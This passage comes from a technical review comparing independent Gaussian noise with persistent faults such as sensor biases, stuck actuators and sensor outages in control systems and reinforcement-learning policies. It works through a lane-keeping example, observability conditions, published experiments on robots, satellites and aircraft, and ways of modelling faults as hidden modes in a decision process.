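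A stuck actuator is a more serious fault because it no longer responds to the command. If it moves the vehicle by $s$ at every step, the vehicle is $100s$ from its starting point after 100 steps, and it keeps going. That is 43 times the spread under independent noise with feedback. Part of the difference comes from losing feedback, without which independent pushes would spread to $10s$ over 100 steps, since the sum of 100 independent draws has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100}\,s$. The remaining factor of 10 arises because the stuck actuator's pushes all have the same direction.

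*Colored Noise in PPO* (2023) illustrates this effect with random walks. A walk with independent steps keeps changing direction and stays in a small area, while one with correlated steps travels further. Researchers sometimes want correlated noise because it helps a learner explore new places, but in a working vehicle the same correlation makes errors build up.

A frozen sensor also cuts the feedback. If the reading freezes at $c$, the controller moves the vehicle by $0.1c$ at every step, first towards the centre and then past it indefinitely. Loss of effectiveness is milder, because an actuator that delivers half of each command still brings the vehicle back to the centre but takes about twice as long. This persistent fault does no lasting harm by itself, but a steady wind that would hold a healthy vehicle 10 centimetres off centre now holds it 20 centimetres off.

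Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, criticise earlier robust reinforcement learning for treating disturbances at different times as unrelated, which allows a wind to blow hard to the southeast at one moment and to the northwest at the next. They suggest that a robot has more trouble balancing when the pushes all come from one side. The lane vehicle example supports this, since a push that reverses at every step displaces the vehicle by only about $0.5s$, while a steady push displaces it by $10s$.

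### What can a policy learn from its readings?

So far the controller has been a fixed rule. A policy could compensate for the fault if its observations contained enough information to identify the fault.

Independent action noise causes no difficulty here, because it only makes the transitions more random and the problem remains a Markov decision process. Past observations contain no information about the next error, so the policy loses nothing by ignoring them. *Discrete-Time Stochastic Control Beyond i.i.d. Noise* (Leon and Kara, 2026) shows that when the noise is correlated over time, the current state is no longer enough, and the policy also needs a running estimate of the noise based on past states and actions.

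They also prove that a policy with a memory of limited length can get close to the best performance if the influence of old noise fades fast enough. A permanent fault does not meet this condition because its next value depends entirely on its last one.

With a constant sensor bias, the full state of the lane example is the pair $(x, b)$, but the policy receives only the sum $x + b$. If this sum is 0.5 metres, the vehicle may be half a metre off-centre with a good sensor and need to move, or it may be centred with a sensor that reads half a metre too high and need to stay where it is. A policy that uses only the present reading has to give the same command in both cases.

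Independent observation noise hides the true state as well, as *CORE-RL* acknowledges. Its effect on a policy without memory is different, though. Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues (2022), in *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives*, describe it with a simple formula. If $T(y \mid x)$ is the probability of reading $y$ when the true state is $x$, a policy $\pi$ behaves like the policy

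$$\bar\pi(a \mid x) = \sum_y T(y \mid x)\,\pi(a \mid y),$$

which is an average of what $\pi$ does at nearby states. For the lane vehicle, the average command is still $-0.1x$, exactly as without noise.

A bias shifts the policy rather than blurring it. Suppose a car brakes only when it measures less than 10 metres to an obstacle. If the measurements have independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the car will brake at about 31% of steps when the obstacle is 10.5 metres away, which is jerky but errs on the safe side. If the sensor instead always reads 1 metre too high, the car won't brake until the obstacle is 9 metres away.

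### Faults that no memory can identify

A policy with memory can compare each reading with its earlier readings and commands. For a constant push $d$ on the lane vehicle, this works very well. Writing $y_t$ for the reading and $a_t$ for the command, and assuming a perfect sensor,

$$y_{t+1} - y_t - a_t = d,$$

so two readings are enough. If there are random pushes as well, the policy can average many such differences, which shrinks the random part and leaves $d$ as it was. The averaging that protects the vehicle from independent noise therefore also reveals a persistent fault. Weather forecasters do something similar when they average the corrections that observations make to their forecasts and use the result to estimate the forecasting model's bias. Bach shows that the random part of this average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ forecasts.

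An ordinary Kalman filter doesn't account for a bias by itself. Bach's filter calculates its uncertainty from the variances of the noise, without including the bias, so the calculated uncertainty is the same however large the bias is.

For a constant *sensor* bias on the lane vehicle, memory is no help at all. Since $y_t = x_t + b$ and the vehicle moves exactly as commanded,

$$y_{t+1} = x_t + a_t + b = y_t + a_t.$$

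The bias has cancelled out. A vehicle that starts at 0.5 metres with no bias produces the same readings as one that starts at zero with a bias of 0.5 metres, no matter what commands the policy gives or how long it waits. No network or filter can use the readings alone to tell the two apart.

Control engineers have a general test for this. They treat the constant fault as an extra state that never changes, and describe the system with four matrices: $A$ for how the state carries over to the next step, $C$ for how the sensors measure it, and $F$ and $G$ for how the fault enters the motion and the readings. *Model-plant mismatch learning offset-free model predictive control* (2020) gives the condition in terms of one combined matrix, in which $I$ is the identity matrix:

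$$\begin{pmatrix} A - I & F \\ C & G \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its rank, which is the number of rows that are not combinations of others, has to equal the number of states plus the number of constant faults. The lane vehicle has one state and one fault, so it needs a rank of 2. For a constant push and for a sensor bias, the matrices are

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

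The first has rank 2 and the second has rank 1. The condition also requires at least as many measured quantities as constant faults, so a vehicle with a single sensor can't separately identify a push and a bias when both are present.

Bach gives a more general version of the argument for linear systems. If shifting every true state by the same amount would not change any observation, no method can detect a model bias that has the same effect as that shift. He adds that observation bias mixes with model bias, so the averaged corrections show only their combined effect.

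Information from outside the readings can help distinguish the bias from the vehicle's true position. If the vehicle always starts exactly in the centre, its first reading equals the bias. If the starting position and the bias are equally uncertain, each with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the best estimate of the bias from the first reading has an uncertainty of $0.71\sigma$, and later readings don't reduce it.

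A small change in the physics also helps. Suppose the road slopes towards the middle of the lane, so that the vehicle rolls back by 5% of its true distance at every step. Then

$$y_{t+1} = 0.95\,y_t + a_t + 0.05\,b,$$

and the bias appears in the readings, because the slope acts on the true position and the controller on the measured one. The signal is weak, however. If random pushes at each step are as large as the bias itself, the policy needs about 400 steps before the standard error of its estimate is down to the size of the bias. By then the vehicle may have left the lane long ago.

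In other systems, whether a bias can be identified depends on how the system moves. *Scalar-Measurement Attitude Estimation on SO(3) with Bias Compensation* (2026) estimates the orientation of a rotating body together with an unknown bias, and proves that, under some further conditions, sufficiently varied rotation makes the bias identifiable. A policy that keeps an aircraft perfectly steady may therefore provide less information about its sensors than one that manoeuvres. A bias can be easier to identify in nonlinear systems. Bach points out that his argument about shifted states generally fails for them, because the same shift has different effects in different places, and those differences can reveal the bias.

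Identifying a fault does not remove it. *Observability analysis and state estimation of lithium-ion batteries* (2015) treats the bias of a battery's voltage sensor as an extra state, and notes that the resulting model is not controllable. No charging current can change the bias, so a controller can at most estimate it and subtract it from the readings.

### Is the bell curve to blame?

The bias in the lane example is itself Gaussian, so these results are not evidence against Gaussian errors as a model. The two simulations draw from the same distribution, with the same standard deviation, and differ only in how often they draw. The variance formula depends on $\sigma$ and $\chi$ but not on the shape of the distribution. If a coin toss at each step made the error either $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$, the vehicle's spread would again be $0.23\sigma$. If the sensor kept the result of the first toss,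 the vehicle would end up at the edge of the lane every time.

*CORE-RL* compares independent Gaussian and uniform noise on a simulated robot that has to reach goals without exceeding a safety budget, with 10,000 episodes per setting. With action noise of 0.10, a policy trained with proximal policy optimisation failed in 10.4% of episodes under Gaussian noise and 10.8% under uniform noise. The same policy failed in 10.6% of episodes without any noise, so this is weak evidence that the shape of the noise is unimportant.

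With observation noise of 0.10 added, the failure rate was 47.9% for Gaussian noise and 32.2% for uniform noise. This gap may reflect the noise's strength as well as its shape. A uniform error between $-0.10$ and $0.10$ has a standard deviation of only 0.058, so if the evaluators used 0.10 as the limit for the uniform noise and as the standard deviation for the Gaussian noise, the uniform noise was weaker.

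The shape of the error distribution does matter for rare, large errors. Independent coin tosses can never push the vehicle past the edge of the lane, because the weights on all past errors add up to 1, but Gaussian errors occasionally do. A single spike of $50\sigma$ would immediately move the vehicle $5\sigma$ sideways, and a Gaussian generator will practically never produce one. The false angle-of-attack values on Qantas flight 72 were errors of this kind. An evaluator should change the distribution to test for spikes and the correlation over time to test for biases.

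The more common weakness of the standard test is that its noise is independent from one step to the next. A satellite controller in *Imitation Learning for Satellite Attitude Control under Unknown Perturbations* (2025), for example, coped with new Gaussian gyroscope noise at each step but not with a constant gyroscope error after the same number of training iterations.

### Where the linear example stops working

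The lane vehicle responds in proportion to any disturbance, however large, but real actuators have limits. Suppose the vehicle can correct by at most 0.5 centimetres per step. A steady wind that pushes it by 0.4 centimetres per step moves it 4 centimetres off-centre, as the formula predicts. For a push of 0.6 centimetres per step, the formula predicts an offset of 6 centimetres, but the actuator can't keep up, and the vehicle drifts away by 0.1 centimetres per step for as long as the wind lasts. Random pushes of the same typical size don't cause this drift, because they average zero and the actuator catches up.

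Independent noise can also turn into a constant error. A controller that calculates air resistance from the square of a measured speed will overestimate it on average at every speed, even if the sensor has no bias. If the true speed is $v$ and the noise $e$ has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $(v+e)^2$ is $v^2 + \sigma^2$. The clipped full-torque command in the first section lost a little torque on average for a similar reason.

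Independent noise can be more dangerous than a persistent fault when a system has a threshold. Suppose a vehicle is standing in the centre of its lane, and a monitor shuts it down permanently if a reading ever exceeds $3\sigma$ in either direction. A Gaussian bias drawn once per episode is that large in only 0.27% of episodes. Independent noise is that large at 0.27% of *steps*, so with 1,000 steps per episode, the monitor would shut the vehicle down in about 93% of episodes.

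Tipping points have the same effect over longer periods. If there is a cliff at the edge of the lane, one crossing is fatal, even if the noise would have brought the vehicle back at the next step. At a rate of 1.3 steps in 100,000, noise would almost certainly send the vehicle over the cliff within a million steps. In the 68% of episodes where the bias is smaller than $\sigma$, the bias would never take it there.

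An alternating push can move some machines further than a steady one. A flexible solar panel with 5% of critical damping (the minimum damping that prevents it from swinging back and forth) moves about ten times as far under a push that alternates at its natural frequency as under a constant push of the same strength. Liang and colleagues' argument about one-sided pushes therefore holds for systems like the lane vehicle but not for every machine.

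Faults and noise also occur together, and their effects on safety don't simply add. A bias of $0.8\sigma$ alone never takes the lane vehicle over the edge, and independent noise alone does so at about one step in 77,000. With both, the bias keeps the vehicle so close to the edge that the noise pushes it over at about 19% of steps. Testing the two separately would show almost no failures.

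## What happens when trained policies meet both noise and persistent faults?

The lane vehicle follows a fixed rule, so a formula gives its response to any error. A trained neural network's response is much harder to calculate. The network may have learned to compensate for a constant error, or it may fail under one that a simple rule could handle. Few experiments seem to test both kinds of error on the same task, and most of those don't make the two errors equally large.

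### The same error, redrawn or held

In *Nonprehensile Planar Manipulation through Reinforcement Learning with Multimodal Categorical Exploration*, Del Aguila Ferrandis, Moura and Vijayakumar (2023) made an unusually careful comparison using a simulated robot that pushes a box across a table to a given position and angle. An attempt succeeds if the box comes to rest within 0.75 cm of the target position and 0.17 radians (9.7°) of the target angle. The policy is an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries memory from one step to the next.

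During training, the simulator added two Gaussian errors to every position and angle that the policy received. It drew one at the start of each episode and kept it fixed throughout, and redrew the other at every step. Both had a standard deviation of 0.1 cm for positions and 0.02 radians for the angle. The researchers then tested the trained policy at other error levels, with 1,000 episodes for each combination and a time limit of 30 seconds. The table gives the success rate and the time to reach the target when only one of the two errors was present.

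| Standard deviation | Redrawn at every step | Held for the episode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.1%, 4.9 s | 99.1%, 4.9 s |
| 0.1 cm, 0.02 rad | 99.7%, 4.7 s | 99.0%, 4.8 s |
| 0.3 cm, 0.06 rad | 99.4%, 5.1 s | 95.7%, 6.2 s |
| 0.45 cm, 0.09 rad | 99.0%, 5.4 s | 84.5%, 9.1 s |

Even the largest redrawn error had no measurable effect on the success rate, although it slowed the robot slightly. A held error of the same size raised the failure rate from 0.9% to 15.5% and nearly doubled the robot's time. The policy had trained with small amounts of both kinds of error, so unfamiliarity with held errors can't explain the gap.

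Simple geometry explains much of it. A policy that always put the box exactly where its readings showed the target would miss the true target by the held error. It would still be within both limits in about 95% of episodes at the 0.3 cm level and 71% at the 0.45 cm level. The measured rate at 0.3 cm is almost the same, so the trained policy did about as well there as this hypothetical one.

Memory could hardly have corrected the error, because pushing a box works the same way anywhere on the table. As with the lane vehicle, the policy cannot detect a shift of the whole scene from its readings.

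At 0.45 cm the policy's success rate was 84.5%, higher than the 71% the geometry predicts. One likely reason is that the episode ends as soon as the box rests close enough to the *true* target, so a policy that keeps nudging the box around the wrong spot can succeed by accident. The longer times fit this explanation.

It would also explain the odd result that, with the largest held error, adding a redrawn error of 0.3 cm raised the success rate from 84.5% to 91.3%, a rise too large to be chance. Del Aguila Ferrandis and colleagues suggest that the more varied readings trigger useful behaviour. Noise made a biased sensor more dangerous for the lane vehicle, which had to stay inside a boundary at every step, whereas the box only has to reach its target once.

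### A gyroscope bias that training did not overcome

*Imitation Learning for Satellite Attitude Control under Unknown Perturbations* also tests policies with noise and bias of the same size. The policies had to turn a simulated 25-kilogram satellite until its antenna pointed within 10° of a target. The simulator drew a gyroscope error with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees per second on each axis, either at every step (noise) or once per episode (bias). With noise, the antenna was within 10° of the target for 98.6% of the test time, compared with 98.2% without any error. With bias, the policy could not control the satellite.

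The researchers also tried a drifting error, a random walk with strengths of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, and the policy could manage only the weakest. After 2,500 seconds, the shorter of the two test lengths, these strengths give typical offsets of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005 degrees per second. The policy failed at the middle strength even though the drift was typically smaller than the harmless noise throughout the test.

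For these results, the researchers trained a separate policy for each perturbation and tested it on that same perturbation from six starting states. The results therefore show that the bias was hard to learn, whereas the pushing experiment shows what happens when an error grows beyond its training level.

The researchers attribute the failure to a shortage of examples. An episode supplies a new noise value at every step but only one bias, so the policy sees far fewer biases in the same amount of training. That is plausible, but the network was also feedforward, so it lacked the memory needed to compare the gyroscope reading with the change in measured orientation. Training for longer and training a recurrent network would have helped to separate the two explanations. The researchers also tried an older learning algorithm and an earlier reward function, but policies trained with those failed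 under the bias too.

A simple controller without memory could probably have coped. Suppose that the torque opposes both the pointing error $\theta$ and the measured rate of turn, $\omega + b$:

$$M = -k_p\,\theta - k_d\,(\omega + b).$$

The satellite comes to rest where the torque is zero, at $\theta = -(k_d/k_p)\,b$. If $k_d/k_p$ is 20 seconds, a bias of 0.1 degrees per second leaves the antenna 2° off target, well inside the limit. This calculation treats each axis separately, but it suggests that the fault was survivable and that the problem was in the training.

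A much larger persistent error in the same study caused no trouble. The researchers rotated the satellite's measured orientation by 15°, 18° and 21° about its three axes and also reduced its torques at random. The antenna was still within 10° of its target 98.4% of the time. The rotation was the same in every training episode, so the network could learn it once, much as it could learn a different target.

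Policies trained with one dead torque axis kept the antenna on target 99.0% of the time without torque about the *y*-axis, 86.7% without the *z*-axis and only 34.7% without the *x*-axis. The researchers attributed the gap to the satellite's different rotational inertia about each axis.

A policy can evidently learn to tolerate a large persistent fault if the fault is always the same. The gyroscope bias was small but changed from episode to episode, so the policy would have had to tolerate a range of biases or estimate the bias in each episode.

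### Sensors that freeze or read zero

Several years earlier, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) had introduced the real-world RL suite, a set of simulated tasks that can be used to test such faults. The suite can add Gaussian noise, freeze a sensor at its last value, or replace a reading with a default value, as in a dropout. The researchers varied the chance of a fault from 0 to 0.7 and its duration from 0 to 50 steps. They trained two learning algorithms for 30,000 episodes on tasks ranging from swinging up a pole on a cart to making a humanoid walk, with five runs for each setting.

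Both frozen and dropped sensors significantly reduced performance. But each policy had trained with the same fault used in its evaluation, so the results again show how hard it is to learn to handle the fault.

The settings also change both how long each fault lasts and how much of the time the sensor is faulty. In the suite's easy setting, a healthy sensor has a 1% chance of failing at each step and each failure lasts one step, so it is faulty about 1% of the time. In the hard setting, with a 10% chance and failures of ten steps, it is faulty a little over half the time. Performance could be worse in the hard setting because the faults last longer or simply because there are more of them. Single-step faults with a probability of about 0.5 would make a better comparison with the hard setting, because the sensor would be faulty for about the same share of the time.

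The suite also provides evidence that networks can learn to ignore fresh noise. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues added up to 100 meaningless readings to the observation, each an independent Gaussian draw with a standard deviation of 1. Training still reached the best performance on three of the four tasks, although it took slightly longer on the walker. The added readings never help to predict anything, so the learner gains nothing by using them.

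The researchers combined noise, brief sensor faults, delays, repeated actions, extra readings and changes in the robot's body, each at a level that alone left performance close to its best. Together, these problems cut one algorithm's score from 983 to 514 on a walking task and from 934 to 103 on the humanoid. The totals don't show how much the sensor faults contributed, but testing each problem separately would have made the algorithm look more robust than it was.

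Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, tested policies on errors absent from training. They trained several algorithms on five simulated locomotion tasks, including HalfCheetah, with ten runs each. They then corrupted a single number in the observation by adding Gaussian noise to it or by replacing it with either zero or a constant 5.

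Soft actor-critic, a widely used learning algorithm, performed best on most of the tasks without errors but deteriorated quickly under noise and under sensor failure. Proximal policy optimisation and a simple random-search method held up better but also lost performance. The comparison controller, a set of oscillators that move the joints in a fixed rhythm, used no sensors, so its performance stayed the same in all the sensor tests. It was much slower to begin with, though, scoring 2400 on HalfCheetah against 10,538 for soft actor-critic.

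These tests provide little evidence about the effect of persistence itself, because the errors also differed in size. A constant 5 is 25 times the standard deviation of the training noise, which was 0.2. Fresh noise with a standard deviation of 5 might have been just as destructive. A sensor stuck at zero has an error equal in size to the true value, so the fault is harmless whenever the true value is near zero.

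The most interesting result favours Gaussian noise. Raffin and colleagues retrained soft actor-critic with noise on the one corrupted sensor, and the new policy kept its performance when that sensor was noisy. They concluded that the policy had learned to ignore the sensor, which it didn't need for the tasks. If so, training with independent noise also protects the policy from persistent faults in that sensor, because a frozen or biased reading can't affect a policy that ignores it.

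This protection works only if the other readings contain enough information. The satellite policy could not stop using its gyroscope as easily, because it would then have to calculate its rate of turn from successive orientations, which requires memory.

### A robot that stops when its camera goes dark

In Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues' *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments* (2024), a simulated robot has 50 steps to find a goal in a 10-by-10-metre maze. Each episode contains a square zone where the robot's sensor is unreliable for as long as the robot stays inside. Some policies use a camera, whose image turns black in the zone. Others use lidar, which measures distances with a laser, and each distance measured in the zone has Gaussian noise of up to five metres.

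The camera results are clearest on a test map without obstacles, where the dark zone surrounded the goal. A policy trained with proximal policy optimisation and a working camera reached the goal in all 100 attempts when there was no dark zone. With a zone three metres wide, it succeeded five times. In most of the other attempts, the robot entered the zone and stopped.

The constant black image probably explains why the robot never recovered. A network without memory always responds to the same input in the same way, so if it responds to a black image by commanding almost no movement, the robot stays in the zone and the image stays black. The fault might have lasted only a few seconds if the robot had kept going, but because it stopped, the fault lasted for the rest of the episode.

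Wisniewski and colleagues also tested an LSTM policy and DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a predictive model of its environment. Both carry information forward in time, so they could in principle have stored the goal's location. After training with a working camera, however, they too failed almost every time the zone was present. Their training had included no blackouts, so they had not needed to learn to use memory this way.

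Training with randomly placed dark zones helped a great deal. On the same test with a three-metre zone, DreamerV3 reached the goal 87 times out of 100, and the LSTM policy 66 times. Two algorithms without memory reached it 74 and 71 times, so memory did not guarantee a better result even after this training. The robot trained with proximal policy optimisation had learned to drive in circles in the dark until it hit the goal, which works well if there are no obstacles.

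The lidar results show the downside of this strategy in a maze with obstacles. The researchers recorded 100 attempts by each of two policies, one trained without noise and the other with noisy zones three metres wide.

| Training | Test | Reached the goal | Crashed | Ran out of time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No noise | No noise | 79 | 21 | 0 |
| No noise | Seven-metre noisy zone | 26 | 24 | 50 |
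| Noisy zones | No noise | 69 | 31 | 0 |
| Noisy zones | Seven-metre noisy zone | 49 | 51 | 0 |

Training with noise nearly doubled the number of successes in the large noisy zone, but it also more than doubled the number of crashes. Running out of time lost the robot 1 point in total, the same as a crash, so when its sensor became unreliable, it would score no worse by driving on and crashing than by stopping. On a real vehicle, stopping would usually be much better than crashing. The success rate alone would not have shown the increase in crashes, and someone who wanted a safer robot might have chosen the wrong policy.

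This experiment also shows that independent noise can be hard to handle. The lidar errors were Gaussian, and with the policy trained without them, the robot ran out of time before reaching its goal in half of its attempts. Wisniewski and colleagues think the noisy readings were unlike anything the policy had met in training. The experiment can't show whether a blackout is worse than noise, because the camera and lidar policies used different sensors and the camera policies mostly had a fixed goal to simplify their training.

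### What would count as an equally large fault?

The pushing and satellite experiments compare errors with the same standard deviation, which isolates the effect of holding an error constant. An engineer with a particular sensor may instead need to test each error at its actual size, since a gyroscope's bias might be ten times smaller or ten times larger than its noise.

On the pushing task, a held error of 0.1 cm did no more harm than a redrawn error of 0.45 cm. If the robot's real cameras had constant errors of 0.1 cm or less, it would hardly matter that the errors persisted. The real robot used a motion-capture system to locate the box and succeeded in 97.3% of 75 attempts. Persistent measurement error was evidently not a serious problem for this robot in its laboratory with well-calibrated cameras, though a bumped camera could immediately make it one.

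*Safe-Control-Gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2022) provides simulated carts and drones to which an experimenter can add disturbances such as white noise, brief impulses, steps and periodic signals. A step added to an observation is a bias that begins at a chosen time. The experimenter can therefore keep the error's size and the affected sensor the same and change only how the error behaves over time. Such a comparison would have made the studies by Raffin and colleagues and by Wisniewski and colleagues easier to interpret.

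Matching the standard deviations is less helpful for actuator faults, because the size of the error depends on the command. A policy that moves gently has smaller errors than one that moves violently with the same fault.

### Policies that coped with lasting faults

Some trained controllers have handled large persistent faults well. *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control* (Dally and van Kampen, 2022) describes a controller trained to fly a simulated Cessna Citation, a small business jet. It remained stable and completed a climbing turn in six failure cases, including a rudder jammed at 15°, a 70% loss of effectiveness in the ailerons (the surfaces that roll the aircraft), icing, and a rearward shift in the centre of gravity. It also coped with biased sensor noise.

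This is good evidence that a controller trained with reinforcement learning can handle some persistent faults. A few features of the problem probably helped. Feedback can make up for weakened ailerons, as it did for the lane vehicle's weakened actuator. A jammed rudder steadily pushes the nose to one side, but the ailerons still work and can counter part of that effect. Airliners and business jets are also designed to be fairly stable, which gives the controller some time to respond. The result covers six simulated failures, and a different manoeuvre might need more control than the damaged aircraft has left.

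A much less forgiving example comes from control theory. In *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* (1978), John Doyle asked how much a system could differ from the designer's model before the optimal linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller became unstable. The paper's abstract, "There are none," means that no such margin is guaranteed.

His system has two states and one sensor:

$$\dot x_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_2 + s\,a + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v.$$

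The dots stand for rates of change, $a$ is the command, and $w$ and $v$ are independent Gaussian noise. The number $s$ is the actuator's effectiveness, as in the earlier equation for actuator faults, and the designer assumes $s = 1$. Without control, both states grow exponentially. The controller estimates them from $y$ with a Kalman filter, so it does have a memory, and its command is proportional to the sum of the two estimates.

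Suppose that the designer wants to keep $1000\,(x_1 + x_2)^2 + a^2$ as small as possible on average, and that the noise has an intensity (the continuous-time counterpart of variance) of 1000 for $w$ and 1 for $v$. The filter's correction gain $d$ and the feedback gain $f$ are then both about 33.7. One condition for stability is

$$d + f - 4 - 2\,(1 - s)\,d f > 0,$$

which fails if the actuator loses more than 2.8% of its effectiveness. The complete set of conditions lowers the limit to 2.7%. The Cessna's ailerons lost 70%, and the aircraft still completed its turn.

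Gaussian action noise would not reveal this weakness. In a linear system, added noise makes the states fluctuate more, but no amount of it can make a stable controller unstable. An engineer who increased the noise would see performance decline smoothly, even though a 3% loss of effectiveness would make the states grow without limit.

Yet independent noise can cure the problem if the engineer uses it in the *design*. The method, known as loop transfer recovery, adds imaginary independent noise to the command when calculating the Kalman filter. The filter then relies less on its prediction of what the command should have done and more on what the sensor measures. The real system stays the same. For Doyle's example, the controller can then tolerate these constant changes in effectiveness:

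| Intensity of imaginary actuator noise | Largest loss | Largest increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.7% | 0.09% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 2.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 84% | 52% |

But the faster filter passes more sensor noise to the actuator, so the controller performs worse while the actuator is healthy.

Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, applied a related idea to learned controllers. They showed on a simple problem of this kind that reinforcement learning with incomplete observations can produce a controller with very little tolerance for such changes. Adding random perturbations at the system's input during training restored some of that tolerance, and changing the size of the perturbations traded performance for robustness. These perturbations would match the independent noise in the calculation above only if they were redrawn at every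 step.

Training with independent noise can therefore protect a policy against a lasting fault, provided that the noise enters where the fault will occur. To check whether it has worked, an engineer still has to test the policy under a lasting reduction in the actuator's effectiveness.

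## How is a lasting fault written into a decision process?

To simulate a motor that has lost half its torque, a program has to keep track of the damage from one step to the next. In a Markov decision process, this record has to be part of the state, so researchers add a variable, the *fault mode* $m$, for which fault is present and how severe it is.

### Adding a fault mode to the state

Suppose that one of HalfCheetah's knee motors is sometimes weak. The mode $m_t$ then has two possible values, healthy and weak, and the simulator needs four rules:

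- a starting distribution $\mu(m_0)$, for example healthy in 95% of episodes;
- a rule for how the mode changes, $q(m_{t+1} \mid m_t, s_t, a_t)$;
- the motion in each mode, $p(s_{t+1}, r_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, m_t)$;
- the observation in each mode, $O(o_t \mid s_t, m_t)$.

In the weak mode, the simulator halves the knee torque before it computes the motion, and the observation rule stays the same. A sensor-fault mode changes the observation but not the physics.

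The pair $(s_t, m_t)$ has the Markov property, so this is still a Markov decision process with a slightly larger state. But the policy normally receives only $o_t$, which doesn't include the mode $m_t$, so the problem is partially observable.

*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) traces this construction to the hidden-mode Markov decision processes of Choi and colleagues in 1999. In these processes, the environment is always in one of a few modes, each with its own dynamics, and the learner can only estimate the mode from past observations. *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives a very similar definition, in which a Markov chain switches between the modes without the learner's knowledge. According to *Multi-Agent Informational Learning Processes* (2020), every hidden-mode process has an equivalent partially observable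 one, and the hidden-mode form suits systems with few modes that seldom change. Most component faults fit this description.

The mode can also be a number, such as the offset $b$ of a biased sensor, or a list of numbers, such as the strengths of a robot's twelve weak joints. Drift is a mode that changes slightly at every step.

### From fresh noise to wear

The rule $q$ determines how long a fault lasts. The common choices are all short:

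| Behaviour | Rule for the next mode |
| --- | --- |
| Fresh error at every step | Draw $m_{t+1}$ from $\mu$, ignoring $m_t$ |
| Same fault for the whole episode | $m_{t+1} = m_t$ |
| Permanent fault with a random onset | Healthy becomes faulty with probability $p$; faulty stays faulty |
| Fault with recovery | Healthy becomes faulty with probability $p$; faulty becomes healthy with probability $r$ |
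| Wear | The change depends on the command $a_t$ |

If the simulator draws a fresh mode at every step, the current mode contains no information about the next one. For a fault that affects only the motion, averaging over the modes gives

$$\bar p(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_m \mu(m)\, p(s' \mid s, a, m),$$

and the mode has disappeared from the problem. If $m$ is a Gaussian error added to the command, this is the standard action-noise test. That test is therefore a fault model too, one in which every fault lasts for a single step.

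A mode that stays the same for the whole episode represents a constant bias or a motor that is weak from the start. Domain randomisation, which trains a policy on many simulated versions of a robot, usually draws a mass or friction value at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed. Training therefore never includes the moment when a healthy robot becomes faulty.

A random onset includes that moment, but the per-step fault probability $p$ has to be chosen carefully. With $p = 0.001$ and episodes of 1,000 steps, 37% of episodes have no fault, and in others the fault begins too late to matter much. With $p = 0.01$, almost every episode has a fault, but the robot is healthy for only about a tenth of the time and gets little practice at normal operation.

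Wear makes the fault depend on the policy. Let $h_t$ be the fraction of its command that a motor delivers, which the earlier actuator equation called $s$. A simple rule is

$$h_{t+1} = h_t - w\,|a_t|.$$

With $w = 0.0001$, a new motor loses 10% of its strength after a thousand steps at full torque and 5% after a thousand steps at half torque. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) distinguishes this kind of change, which depends on past actions, from passive change, which doesn't, and lists many earlier methods that handle only the passive kind. Under a wear rule, two policies in the same test face different faults, because the one that uses less torque wears its motors more slowly. Such a test is fair for comparing how long the robots last, but poor for comparing how well they cope with a given fault.

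### A sensor that is out 10% of the time

Suppose a vehicle travels at 10 metres per second and reads its distance sensor ten times a second, so it covers one metre per step. The sensor gives no reading 10% of the time, but this figure does not specify how long each outage lasts.

A two-state chain with an entry probability $p$ and an exit probability $r$ can describe both short and long outages. Communications engineers use the same chain for radio links that lose data in bursts, and call it the Gilbert-Elliott model. *Reliability and Error Burst Length Analysis of Wireless Multi-Connectivity* (2019) gives the share of time in the bad state as

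$$\frac{p}{p + r}.$$

The length of an outage has a geometric distribution with mean $1/r$, as *Layered Constructions for Low-Delay Streaming Codes* (2013) notes, and the gaps between outages have mean $1/p$. If the sensor fails with probability 10% at each step, independently of earlier steps, the probability $r$ of leaving an outage is 90%. Outages last longer if $r$ is 2%, and the probability $p$ of entering one must then be 0.22% to keep the sensor in outage for 10% of steps.

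| | Independent outages | Lasting outages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of entering an outage, per step | 10% | 0.22% |
| Chance of leaving an outage, per step | 90% | 2% |
| Share of time without a reading | 10% | 10% |
| Outages per 1,000 steps | 90 | 2 |
| Average length | 1.1 steps | 50 steps |
| Average distance travelled blind | 1.1 m | 50 m |

The two kinds of outage differ more than their averages do. About one in ten of the lasting outages is longer than 114 steps, while only one in a billion of the independent ones reaches ten steps. If the vehicle can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 10 metres to stop. Braking is unnecessary for a gap of one metre, but failing to brake for a gap of fifty metres would be dangerous. Nothing in training with only independent outages would teach a policy to brake.

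The correlation between the sensor's condition at one step and the next is $1 - p - r$, which plays the same role as $\chi$ in the lane example. It is zero for the independent outages and 0.98 for the lasting ones. Lasting outages also make results more variable. About one 1,000-step episode in ten contains no outage, so an evaluator needs more episodes to get a reliable average.

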